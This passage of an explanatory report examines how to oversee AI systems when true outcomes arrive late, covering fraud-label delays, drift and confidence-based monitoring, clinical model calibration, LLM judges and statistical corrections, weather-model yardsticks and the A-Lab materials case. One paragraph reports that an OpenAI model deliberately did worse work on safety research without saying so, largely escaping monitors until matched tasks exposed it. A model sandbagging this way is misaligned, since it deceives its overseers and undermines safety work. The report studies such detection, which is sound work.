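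Prati and de Faria make the same distinction. If neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome, the measured performance is out of date but not biased. They also cite a 2026 study by Parreira and Prati that compared seven delay lengths on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew.

Slow confirmation also increases the number of cases an evaluator needs when an event is rare. Prati and de Faria calculate how many recent cases an evaluator must keep in view to have a good chance of seeing at least one confirmed example. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and labels are immediate, about 3,000 payments give a 95% chance of including a fraud, by the same arithmetic as the miles without a crash. If the bank processes another 100,000 payments before it can confirm whether a given payment was fraudulent, the evaluator needs to look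 back over 103,000. If the bank also checks only half of its payments, chosen at random, the number rises to 106,000.

Even this is optimistic if the events come in bursts, as fraud often does. In one of their simulations, the rare event made up about 8% of cases, and the evaluator looked at the latest 60. If the events had been spread at random, fewer than 1% of such windows would have contained no events. Because they came in bursts, 58% contained none. Sensitivity can't be calculated for a window without events, and some standard software then records it as zero, which looks like a sudden failure of the model. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value instead.

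Their method of filling in missing outcomes with the model's own probabilities brought the measured sensitivity back towards its true value on some of the real datasets. It was less successful for specificity and for precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be positive. Any error in the model's probabilities carries over into the correction, so the method is least reliable when a model has just begun to fail.

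Late labels also slow down a model that keeps learning. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 such methods on six artificial and six real data streams, including credit card fraud. They delayed the labels on purpose. On the artificial streams, where they controlled when the underlying pattern changed, the delay ranged from 0.25 to 2 times the duration of the change. They let each model predict the same case again after it had learned from 100 more labels.

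The second prediction made up for the damage from the delay when the pattern was changing, but it made no difference when the pattern was stable. So a late label does the most harm when the pattern changes before the label arrives. But a better second prediction often comes too late to be useful, because the bank gains little from recognising a fraud a week after it let the payment through. An evaluator measuring how well the bank was protected should therefore score the first prediction.

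Nine of the 15 methods also created artificial examples of the rare outcome because there were few real ones. This added a detectable benefit over the second prediction in only one of the tests on real data. Awad and Sengar also found that the methods with the best balance of cost and performance on artificial streams were not the best on real data, so a bank would have to test the methods on its own records.

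Overseers can sometimes pay to get labels sooner. A bank can phone customers about recent payments instead of waiting for complaints, and a hospital can call patients instead of waiting for them to return. In Gaikwad's analysis, if 3,000 of 10,000 labels arrive in time, getting another 500 early for randomly chosen cases makes the data about as useful as 3,500 labels. This works for fraud because the fraud has already happened and only the record is late. It can't shorten the outcome horizon. A hospital can scan women again after six months, but that scan can't find a tumour that will form in the second year.

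## How automated audit compares, and how outcomes can correct it

A breast-screening clinic has to wait two years to learn which tumours its AI missed, but it can use software to audit the AI's inputs and outputs the same day. The audit only predicts the outcomes, though, so the clinic still needs the actual outcomes to measure how accurate the audit is.

| Kind of audit | What it reads | How soon it answers | What it can't detect |
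|---|---|---|---|
| Input-drift statistics | The data going into the model | Seconds for one case, days or weeks for a trend | A change in what the same data mean |
| Performance estimates without labels | The probabilities the model attaches to its answers | As soon as there are enough predictions | Probabilities that have become wrong |
| LLM judges | The model's text, sometimes with a patient's record or a reference answer | Seconds or minutes per case | Errors the judge shares, and facts missing from the text |

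### Drift in the inputs

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. An input-drift statistic looks for the first kind by comparing recent data with data from a period when the model worked well. Banks often use the population stability index. They sort payments into bands and, for each band, multiply the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one. Suppose small, medium and large payments used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is

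(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) + 0 + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.24

Financial firms commonly treat an index value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. The index also can't distinguish a shift caused by Christmas shopping, which the model may handle well, from one caused by a new type of fraud.

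Solozobov tested drift monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, deliberately changing the data and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of monitors detected the drift every time the inputs had changed. When the inputs looked the same but different transactions were fraudulent, it never detected the change. No monitor that reads only the inputs could detect this kind of drift, because the inputs contain no sign of it. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause it, since they want their payments to look ordinary. Real changes to the inputs may also be subtler than the ones Solozobov introduced, so the monitors may not detect all of them in practice.

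Hospitals can monitor images in a similar way. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, fed old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI products to simulate live monitoring. Images took an average of 20 seconds to get from intake to the monitoring dashboard. At the one trust with usable data, the software flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and about 90% of those had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient.

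The number 78 is little guide to how many of the images were poor, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images. The software would have flagged a little under a tenth of them however good they were. The researchers also monitored how often each AI reported each finding, and the rate changed noticeably for four findings. A rise in reported chest masses could mean that the AI had got worse or that more patients had masses. It could also be a false alarm, because the researchers ran many such tests, each with a 5% chance of one. They did not measure whether either AI was right. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

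The other trust's data were unusable because the platform deleted them after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them. This would be a serious flaw in real use, because many outcomes take longer than 30 days to arrive and there would be no record of the alarms left to compare them with.

### Accuracy estimated from the model's own confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation is meant to estimate whether a model's accuracy has changed, which a drift statistic does not show. It needs no outcomes because it assumes the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a bank's model scores five payments and blocks those it gives at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent.

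| Predicted chance of fraud | Decision | Chance that the decision is right | The same, after fraudsters change their methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Block | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | Block | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Block | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Allow | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Allow | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.78** | **0.64** |

If the model is well calibrated, blocking a payment with a fraud probability of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten, and allowing one with a probability of 0.3 is right seven times out of ten. The expected accuracy is the average of the third column, 78%. The bank should also expect 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 frauds among the payments it blocked and 2.7 among all five, which gives an estimated sensitivity (the share of frauds it catches) of about 85%.

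This works well when the mix of cases changes but the probabilities stay accurate. If more payments have probabilities close to 0.5, the estimated accuracy correctly falls. The bank then knows that the shift affects accuracy, which it could not have learned from the stability index.

The last column shows how the method fails. Fraudsters have learned to imitate the kind of payment the model rates as low-risk, so the fourth payment now has a 60% chance of being fraudulent and the fifth a 50% chance, but the model still gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The bank therefore still estimates 78% accuracy and 85% sensitivity, when the true figures have fallen to 64% and 68%. Solozobov notes that the estimates are usually too high, and are least reliable when a bank most needs them. The bank would need recent outcomes to correct the probabilities, and it was using this method because it had none.

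### Four clinical systems after deployment

Evidence from hospitals suggests that an AI system's probabilities often become inaccurate before other aspects of its performance decline. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds in that time. The figures below compare each system's performance in testing, in its first six months of use and afterwards.

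| System and what it predicts | Typical wait for the outcome | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

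A calibration slope of 1 means patients' risks differ by as much as the model predicts. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual odds are only about five times as high. In systems A and B, the slope fell substantially in the first six months while the AUC hardly changed. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but were increasingly wrong about how large the risks were. A confidence-based estimate relies on the predicted risks, so it would probably have been too optimistic.

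Kopanitsa then looked at which label-free signals changed along with the calibration slope. The share of missing inputs was the most consistent. Calibration was worse in all four systems when more of the expected data were missing at the time of a prediction. In A and B, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. Calibration was also worse in all four systems when the set of available inputs changed, and in every system except C when data arrived late.

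Tracking other signals would not have revealed the decline in calibration. Shifts in patients' demographics, such as age, had no clear connection with calibration in any system, and neither did clinicians' responses to alerts, including overrides, in the two systems that recorded them.

These associations don't show how an alarm would perform. Kopanitsa did not set a threshold for missing data and count the correct and false warnings it gave. All four systems got worse, so there was also no stable system in which to measure how often missing data increase without harm. The four systems' monthly figures provide fewer than a hundred data points.

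The signals may not have saved much time either. The decline took months and system A's outcomes arrived within three days, so checking outcomes monthly would have revealed the problem almost as soon as the missing data did. Label-free signals should help most with system C, where a diagnosis could take eight weeks to confirm, but late data gave no clear warning there.

The slopes may also have fallen partly because treatment prevented the predicted events. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act on high scores, lost the most calibration. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a model can influence the outcomes used to check it, but we can't tell from the data how much of the decline this explains. Counts of missing inputs avoid this problem because the hospital can make them before anyone acts on the prediction. Kopanitsa recommends using such signals as a first warning and outcomes to confirm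 it, which seems sensible as long as the hospital investigates the warnings.

### What medical LLM judges are compared with

Tracking missing data and drifting probabilities is of little use for checking a discharge summary or a chatbot's advice, so developers of systems that generate such text increasingly use LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 134 studies that used them, 127 of which were published since the start of 2025. The review compared the judges with medical experts on three measures.

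| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that match the experts' | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These results are good on average, but they depend on the details of the comparison. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%. Another judge's kappa was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but fell to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria and worst on open-ended ones such as counselling.

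*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons of LLM judges with physicians. Five language models answered 3,800 questions from a set of flashcards for German medical students, and ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked the answers. The best LLM judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (kappa of 0.694 against 0.709).

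The judges also had weaknesses that an overall kappa may not show. Four of the five models that had answered the questions marked their own answers more generously than judges from other model families did. Physicians declined to mark answers more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine judges declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. A hospital that relied on one of those seven judges to refer uncertain cases to a doctor would therefore refer hardly any.

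The physicians could see a reference answer, and the study involved no patients. It is good evidence that an LLM can mark examination answers, but Philipp and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish clinical safety.

The same limitation applies to most of the research on medical LLM judges. It compares the judges with experts, so we can draw conclusions about patients from it only if the judges agree with the experts and the experts are right about what happens to patients. The experts can be wrong. In the Nigerian clinic study, for example, the on-site physicians failed to order the right test for 63 of the 79 positive laboratory results, and a judge that copied them perfectly would have approved of those failures.

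Weaknesses in the two links also compound. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.69 with experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlate at 0.5 with patients' outcomes. If the judge's scores contain no information about outcomes beyond what the experts' scores contain, they correlate with outcomes at 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.35. The Kenyan studies of AI Consult had a similar pattern, with the largest improvement in the LLM judges' reviews and no clear improvement in patients' health.

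The review recommends running judges in "silent mode", in which they assess real cases without anyone acting on the results. A hospital could store the judge's verdicts and later compare them with what happened to the patients, knowing that the verdicts had not influenced their care.

Companies also use automated monitors to watch AI systems that do research or write code, where there is no patient to follow up. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company's monitors mostly missed this, but it became apparent when OpenAI gave the model matched tasks, presented either as safety research or as another kind of research, and graded how much of each it completed. The grade depended on what the model had accomplished, which may be harder to disguise than a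 lack of effort, though it was not a physical outcome like a blood test result or a crash. OpenAI needed the matched tasks for comparison because a low score on safety tasks alone could have meant that they were difficult.

Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model until it had added new tests and monitoring.

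### Correcting a judge with a few outcomes

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if someone measures how large the mistakes are. Suppose an LLM judge reviews 100,000 cases handled by a medical AI and reports that 4% were failures. The hospital follows up 1,000 of these cases, chosen at random, and finds that 6% were failures. The judge's verdicts on the same 1,000 cases look like this:

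| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a failure | 35 | 5 |
| Judge reported no failure | 25 | 935 |

The judge missed 25 failures and reported five that had not happened, so its count was 20 too low. That is an error of two percentage points. Prediction-powered estimation adds this error to the judge's result for all the cases:

estimated failure rate = judge's average over all cases + average of (outcome − judge's verdict) where the outcome is known

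Here the estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. This matches the failure rate in the 1,000 outcomes alone, but only because the judge's estimate for those 1,000 was also 4%. If the judge's estimate had been 5% for those cases and still 4% overall, the hospital would conclude that its sample contained more failures than usual by chance. The correction would then be one percentage point, and the corrected estimate would be 4% + 1% = 5%.

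Combining the judge with the measured outcomes narrows the margin of error. The 1,000 outcomes alone give an estimate of 6% plus or minus 1.5 points. The judge alone gives 4% plus or minus 0.1 points, which is precise but wrong. Together they give 6% plus or minus 1.1 points, a margin that would have required about 1,900 outcomes without the judge.

The judge helps because it is right in most cases, so the differences between its verdicts and the outcomes vary less than the outcomes themselves do. How much it helps depends on its correlation with the outcomes, which is 0.7 in this example. If the hospital gives the judge's scores the best possible weight and has plenty of them, the share of outcomes it still needs is

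1 − (correlation)²

At a correlation of 0.7, this is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so using the judge roughly halves the number of outcomes needed. The reduction shrinks quickly as the correlation falls.

| Judge's correlation with outcomes | Outcomes needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.35 | 880 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

The review's median of 0.69 doesn't apply to this table, because it is a correlation with experts, not with outcomes. The judge in the two-link example has a correlation of 0.35 with outcomes and would save the hospital only 12% of its follow-up.

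Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), cited in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. The judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own, and it also gets 900 right. Whenever the judge's own answer is wrong, its mark is wrong too, so it makes 100 wrong marks. At best, these all fall on correct answers, and the judge catches all 100 of the model's errors. Even then, half of the 200 answers it rejects are correct. Its marks have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, and using them saves 44% of the labels.

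This limit is likely to affect evaluations of the most capable model available, because there may be no better model to judge it. A judge with extra information can overcome this limit. For example, a judge that sees a laboratory result the model did not have may be more accurate than the model, even if it is no more capable.

### Which cases to follow up

The correction works only if the followed-up cases are representative of the rest, or if the analyst knows how likely each case was to be chosen. Following up only the cases that the judge reported as failures can make the estimate worse. In the example, the hospital would examine 40 cases, find that five of them had not failed, and lower its estimate from 4% to 3.5%. The true rate is 6%, but all 25 missed failures are among the cases the hospital didn't examine, and following up more cases chosen in the same way would never find them.

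*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this error can persist no matter how many cases are reviewed, and gives the standard remedy. The hospital can follow up some cases more often than others, as long as it records each case's probability of being followed up and weights the case by the inverse of that probability. Suppose it follows up every reported failure and a random tenth of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases, it would follow up 400 reported failures and 960 others, and should find about 50 false alarms and 25 missed failures. Each missed failure represents ten, so the judge's count of failures is 250 − 50 = 200 too low, which is again two percentage points.

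The most efficient plan is to follow up more of the cases in which the judge tends to be wrong. If its errors vary five times as much among emergency patients as among routine ones, the hospital would follow up emergency patients about √5, or 2.2, times as often under Ao and colleagues' formula. In their simulations, this approach cut the total cost by about half compared with reviewing all cases at the same rate. They also recommend a minimum rate for every type of case, because a hospital that never checks a group can't discover that the judge has started making mistakes on it.

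That minimum is easy to lose when AI takes over a whole task. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting an AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules currently prohibit. A hospital can now audit its AI by looking for cases where it and the radiologist disagree. If radiologists stopped reading the X-rays that the AI labels normal, there would be no disagreements to find, and all the missed disease would be among the X-rays nobody read. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random selection of these unread X-rays. This would supply the missing part of the sample, although the radiologist's opinion would still be a substitute for finding out whether the patient was ill.

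Ao and colleagues' own tests also used human opinion as the truth. In one, the method had to choose the best of three set-ups for sorting customer support tickets. It chose correctly in all 40 runs with human verdicts on only 10% of the tickets, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 90% saving in review costs. But the best set-up was well ahead of the others. A few verified results can remove a judge's bias, but they can't reliably identify the best of several close candidates. When the method had to pick the best of six chatbots that were closer together, it succeeded in 32% of runs, compared with 17% for a random choice.

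### When the correction comes from an older model

The method always relies on old outcomes, which is its weak point. By the time the hospital has measured the judge's error, it may have replaced the AI that the judge was grading. Suppose the judge marks 3% of a new model's cases as failures, compared with 4% of the old model's. The hospital has no outcomes for the new model yet, so it adds the old correction of two points and gets 5%, which appears to be an improvement on the old model's 6%.

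But the new model may also write more convincingly, so that the judge overlooks more of its failures. If its true failure rate is 7%, the correction should have been four points, and the hospital has adopted a worse model. The hospital could not have detected this from the judge's scores. Ao and colleagues prove that when a judge's bias can differ between systems, no number of scores is enough to identify the better one. For any method that uses only the scores, there are two possible situations in which the scores look the same but different systems are best, and in one of them the method must choose wrongly at least half the time.

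A different kind of correction lasts longer in some circumstances. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the estimate, instead of adding a fixed amount. In its simplest form, this correction is

failure rate = (judge's rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the judge detected 35 of 60 failures (58%) and raised a false alarm in 5 of the 940 other cases (0.5%). Suppose the hospital keeps its old model but starts to treat sicker patients, and the judge's reported failure rate doubles to 8%. Adding two points gives 10%. The formula gives 13%, which is the better estimate if the judge still misses the same share of failures, because there are now more failures to miss. But for the new model, the formula gives 4.3%, which is even further from the true 7%, because it assumes the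 judge detects 58% of failures and the new model's failures are harder to detect.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that small changes in the wording of an AI judge's instructions can alter how strictly it marks, so a correction measured with one version of the instructions may not suit another.

The only dependable solution is to collect some outcomes for the new model. With a hundred outcomes, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, which is too wide for the hospital to tell 5% from 7%. A thousand would reduce it to about 1.1 points. The old correction is a reasonable first guess while these outcomes come in, particularly if the update was small, but it is weak evidence for choosing the new model over the old one.

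### Outcomes that come back late

Even for a single model, the outcomes come in gradually, and Ao and colleagues developed a way to make an estimate before they have all arrived. Their method leaves the missing outcomes out of the correction and widens the margin of error to allow for the worst they could turn out to be. The estimate stays valid at every point, even if failures take longer to come back than successes. Someone who stops as soon as one system is clearly better will wait longer than if the outcomes had been immediate, but the extra wait is no more than the longest delay.

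In 60 test runs with delayed results, the method always chose the better of two language models, usually after no more than three extra rounds. This was an easy test, since one model was right every time and the other about 7% of the time. The delays were also typical of human reviewers with a queue of work, which are short compared with the wait to see whether a patient develops cancer or a borrower defaults on a loan.

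When outcomes are slow to arrive, the protection adds a wide margin to the estimate. If the hospital chose its 1,000 cases at random, the extra margin is about equal to the share of results still missing. With 200 missing, it is 20 percentage points, which makes an estimate of 6% useless, but it shrinks to one point when only ten are missing. If 50 patients have moved away and can't be traced, the extra margin never falls below five points.

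A hospital can avoid the extra margin by assuming that the missing results resemble those that have arrived, but often they don't. Subtle medical errors, like subtle frauds, probably take longer to discover. Using only cases old enough for nearly all the results to have arrived is usually safer, though the estimate then describes the model as it was when it judged those cases.

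## Which domains return outcomes in time for oversight

A hospital that waits for complete results may get accurate evidence about a model it has already replaced. Whether outcomes arrive in time for oversight depends on three time intervals.

The harm clock measures how long a faulty system can run before it does damage that nobody would accept or nobody can undo. A bank can lift a mistaken block on a card within minutes, but a missed case of sepsis can kill a patient within days. The replacement clock measures how long the developer will keep the present model in use. The response clock measures how long people need to act on a warning, for example by going back to the previous version. Outcome evidence arrives in time if

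feedback latency + response time

is shorter than both the time to unacceptable harm and the time to replacement. A result that misses the deadline can still improve the next model, but it can't protect the people who were exposed to this one.

It is easy to forget that responding to a problem also takes time. Waymo needed weeks to correct its school-bus fault after its engineers noticed it. Banks can be slower. Solozobov points out that regulated financial companies must validate software by hand before releasing it. Together with late outcomes, this can stretch the time between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation to six months or more.

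### How much harm comes first

A simple formula estimates the damage a fault does before anyone can know about it:

harm before detection = uses per day × added harm per use × latency in days

Suppose a medical chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day, and an update causes one additional serious injury per 100,000 conversations, or one every two days. If outcomes arrive after 14 days, the update will have injured seven people. If they arrive after two years, it will have injured 365. If the company then needs another month to withdraw the update, 15 more people will be injured in either case.

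"Added" means compared with what would have happened without the update. If the chatbot as a whole prevents more injuries than it causes, switching it off also does harm, so going back to the previous version is better.

The formula gives a minimum, because it assumes that the first outcomes to arrive will reveal the fault, and usually they won't. In the earlier example of a doubled crash rate, the alarm came after about 32 crashes, 16 more than normal. A fleet twice as large would reach 32 crashes in half the time, but 16 of them would still be extra. It would also have twice as many extra crashes for each day that the crash reports are late.

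### Ten domains compared

Some of the horizons below are simply the time until the predicted date, as with a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or a projection for 2050. The fraud figures come from Solozobov, the acute-care figures from two of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, and the screening figures from the MASAI trial. The laboratory is the A-Lab in California, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

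| Domain | Outcome | Horizon | Realistic total latency | Independence | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, next day | Metered consumption | 1 day | Days | High, unless the forecast changes prices and so demand | Yes |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature, rain | 3 days | Days | High for station readings, lower for a reanalysis | Yes |
| Card fraud | Customer's report | None (the fraud has already happened) | Days to weeks, or 120 days and more for a full evaluation | Fairly high, but the customer has to notice | For obvious fraud |
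| Automated materials laboratory | X-ray pattern of the product | Until the sample is made | Days (355 experiments in 17 days) | High for the instrument, lower for the automated reading | If someone checks the reading |
| Acute care | Transfer to intensive care, or sepsis | 1 day for transfers | 1–3 days for transfers, 3–14 days for sepsis | Lower when the warning changes the treatment | For trends, not for the patient |
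| Loan default within a year | Missed payments | 1 year | More than a year | High for loans granted, no outcome for the rest | No |
| Breast cancer screening | Interval cancers | 2 years | 4 years 9 months | High | Often not before the software changes |
| Reoffending within two years | New arrest or conviction | 2 years | More than 2 years | Mixed, because arrests depend on where police look | No |
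| Drug development | Patients' health in trials | Years | Years | High in a blinded trial | For most patients, not for the model |
| Climate projection for 2050 | Temperature, rain | 24 years | Decades | High | No |

Slow feedback is less worrying in drug development than in lending or the courts. An AI that proposes a drug may be obsolete before the trials finish, but regulators normally keep the drug off the market until then, so it does little harm in the meantime. Lenders and courts act on a model's predictions straight away, so bad predictions can do harm before the outcomes are known.

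The best available check on a climate model is to run it on past decades and compare the results with what happened. This is weaker evidence if the developers trained or adjusted the model on those same decades. It also can't show how well the model will do in a climate warmer than any in the record.

Feedback times can also differ within a domain. At the pace assumed earlier, a self-driving fleet could show within two days that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but would need at least 16 months to show the same for deaths. A doctor can check within hours whether an AI should have renewed a prescription for blood pressure tablets, but it takes weeks or months to learn whether the patient's blood pressure stayed under control, and years to learn whether the patient had a stroke. Overseers should therefore apply the clocks to each outcome separately, because a good early result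 is reassuring only about the faults it could have revealed.

### Weather forecasts and the choice of yardstick

A thermometer reading on Thursday is enough to check Monday's temperature forecast for that day. Weather forecasts are also easier to check than medical predictions, because acting on a storm warning may save lives but doesn't change the storm, while treating a patient can change the predicted outcome.

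Many weather models produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of a single one. If 16 of 20 forecasts exceed 40°C, the model gives that temperature an 80% chance. One common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the temperature exceeds 40°C, the 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 30% forecast scores 0.49. Evaluators average the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better. They can also count misses, which are record temperatures higher than every forecast in the ensemble.

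By such measures, AI models now do better than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). But the size of the advantage depends on which record of the weather evaluators use. The usual choice is ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) explains that ERA5 combines historical observations with an earlier version of the IFS, the physics-based forecasting model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the estimate of the present weather that ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts start from.

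Google DeepMind's AI model GenCast missed about as many heat records as the IFS when both were measured against HRES-fc0, but its miss rate was much lower than the IFS's when measured against ERA5. ERA5 favours GenCast, which learned from it, and HRES-fc0 favours the IFS, which produced it. GenCast's result against HRES-fc0 is therefore good evidence that it is at least comparable to the IFS, while its result against ERA5 is weaker evidence that it is better. NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, outperformed the IFS against both datasets, but that test used temperatures well above the ground, which are easier to forecast.

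A reanalysis can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that a thermometer reads 40°C but ERA5 gives 38°C for the same place and hour.

| | Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained on ERA5 | 38.5°C | 0.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Physics-based model | 39.5°C | 1.5°C | 0.5°C |

The AI has learned ERA5's tendency to underestimate extreme heat, so scoring it against ERA5 rewards the same mistake. The knee X-ray study may have had the same problem.

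Rain is a more serious problem than temperature. ERA5 does not directly use rainfall measurements, such as those from radar, and its rainfall figures often differ greatly from rain gauge readings, according to *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026). *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) adds that ERA5 is too dry over the United States. An AI trained on ERA5 could learn to predict too little rain, and comparing its forecasts with ERA5 would not reveal the error.

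Station readings avoid this circularity, but each station measures only one spot. A global model forecasts an average over a much larger area, so the two can differ even if the model is right. Many parts of the world also have few stations, so *Extreme Weather Bench* uses direct observations where it can and ERA5 elsewhere. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* uses American stations, but many of them lack long records, so it relies on ERA5 to define how much rain counts as extreme.

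An easy precaution is to repeat the comparison with a second measure, as *Beyond the record* (2026) does for records set in 2022. If the ranking changes, the choice of measure matters, but agreement between two model-based measures doesn't prove that either is right.

The need for a whole year of records also shows that some feedback on weather forecasts is slow. A forecaster could notice within a week or two that a new model runs two degrees too cold, but judging it on the most dangerous heatwaves may take several summers, unless it is tested on past heatwaves.

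### A fast experiment with a slow correction

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders with robots. A machine-learning model proposes a recipe for a target compound, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. An instrument then scatters X-rays off the product and records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Two more machine-learning models work out which compounds would produce that pattern, and other software checks the fit. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the attempt counts as a success. Otherwise, the A-Lab tries another recipe.

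In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had run 355 experiments in 17 days and made 41 of its 58 targets, all described as new. This is close to ideal for oversight, because the laboratory gets about 21 results a day, it can change the next recipe immediately, and a failed powder harms nobody.

Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London objected that the software had misread many of the patterns. A fuller analysis by Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials (Chemistry World, 2024).

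Part of the criticism concerned disorder, in which different kinds of atom share the same positions in a crystal more or less at random. In an ordered crystal, each kind has its own positions. The laboratory targeted only ordered crystals, and the critics found that two-thirds of these were ordered versions of compounds already known in disordered form. The two versions can produce very similar patterns, so the software could report a new compound when the robots had made a known one. Palgrave also called the automated fitting of the patterns "completely novice human level".

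Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory with Yan Zeng, agreed that a person could fit the patterns better. But he maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds, and that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, not what the best human can do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reread the patterns by hand and reported the results in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. This lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. They also explained that they had meant the materials were new to the laboratory's software, "not necessarily new to science".

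Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates the correction to January 2026 and gives a misidentification rate of 12%. That rate seems to count all five removed compounds out of 41, but only four had an uncertain identity, and an uncertain identification may still be correct.

The correction therefore supports most of the software's identifications but concedes much of the criticism about novelty. It was published 26 months after the paper, though the experiments took 17 days.

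A more careful reading of the same X-ray patterns can't always identify the material. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) explains that X-ray diffraction reveals a material's structure but not directly its composition, so a mixture of two known compounds can sometimes fit a pattern as well as a single new compound does. Telling them apart requires another instrument, such as one that measures which elements are present in each grain. The X-ray pattern was independent of the AI, as a blood test is, but its interpretation depended on the AI.

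The speed of an automated laboratory makes such mistakes more harmful. When the A-Lab wrongly records a success, it stops trying to make that target. It also stores the reactions it infers from its experiments and uses them to skip experiments whose results it can predict. One misread pattern can therefore keep it from running the experiments that would have exposed the error.

Fei and colleagues, several of whom worked on the A-Lab, wrote software that lists every combination of compounds that fits a pattern well and leaves ambiguous cases to an expert or another instrument, so only the doubtful results are delayed. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer laboratory that uses this software and has LLM agents choose the experiments. The software identified the main compounds in every pattern, but it sometimes matched several compounds to a single peak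 or missed small impurities. The agents receive a measure of how well each reading fits, so they can give poor fits less weight.

### Loans that outlast the economy they were made in

For a lender, a missed payment is hard to misread, but it can come after the conditions that produced it have changed.

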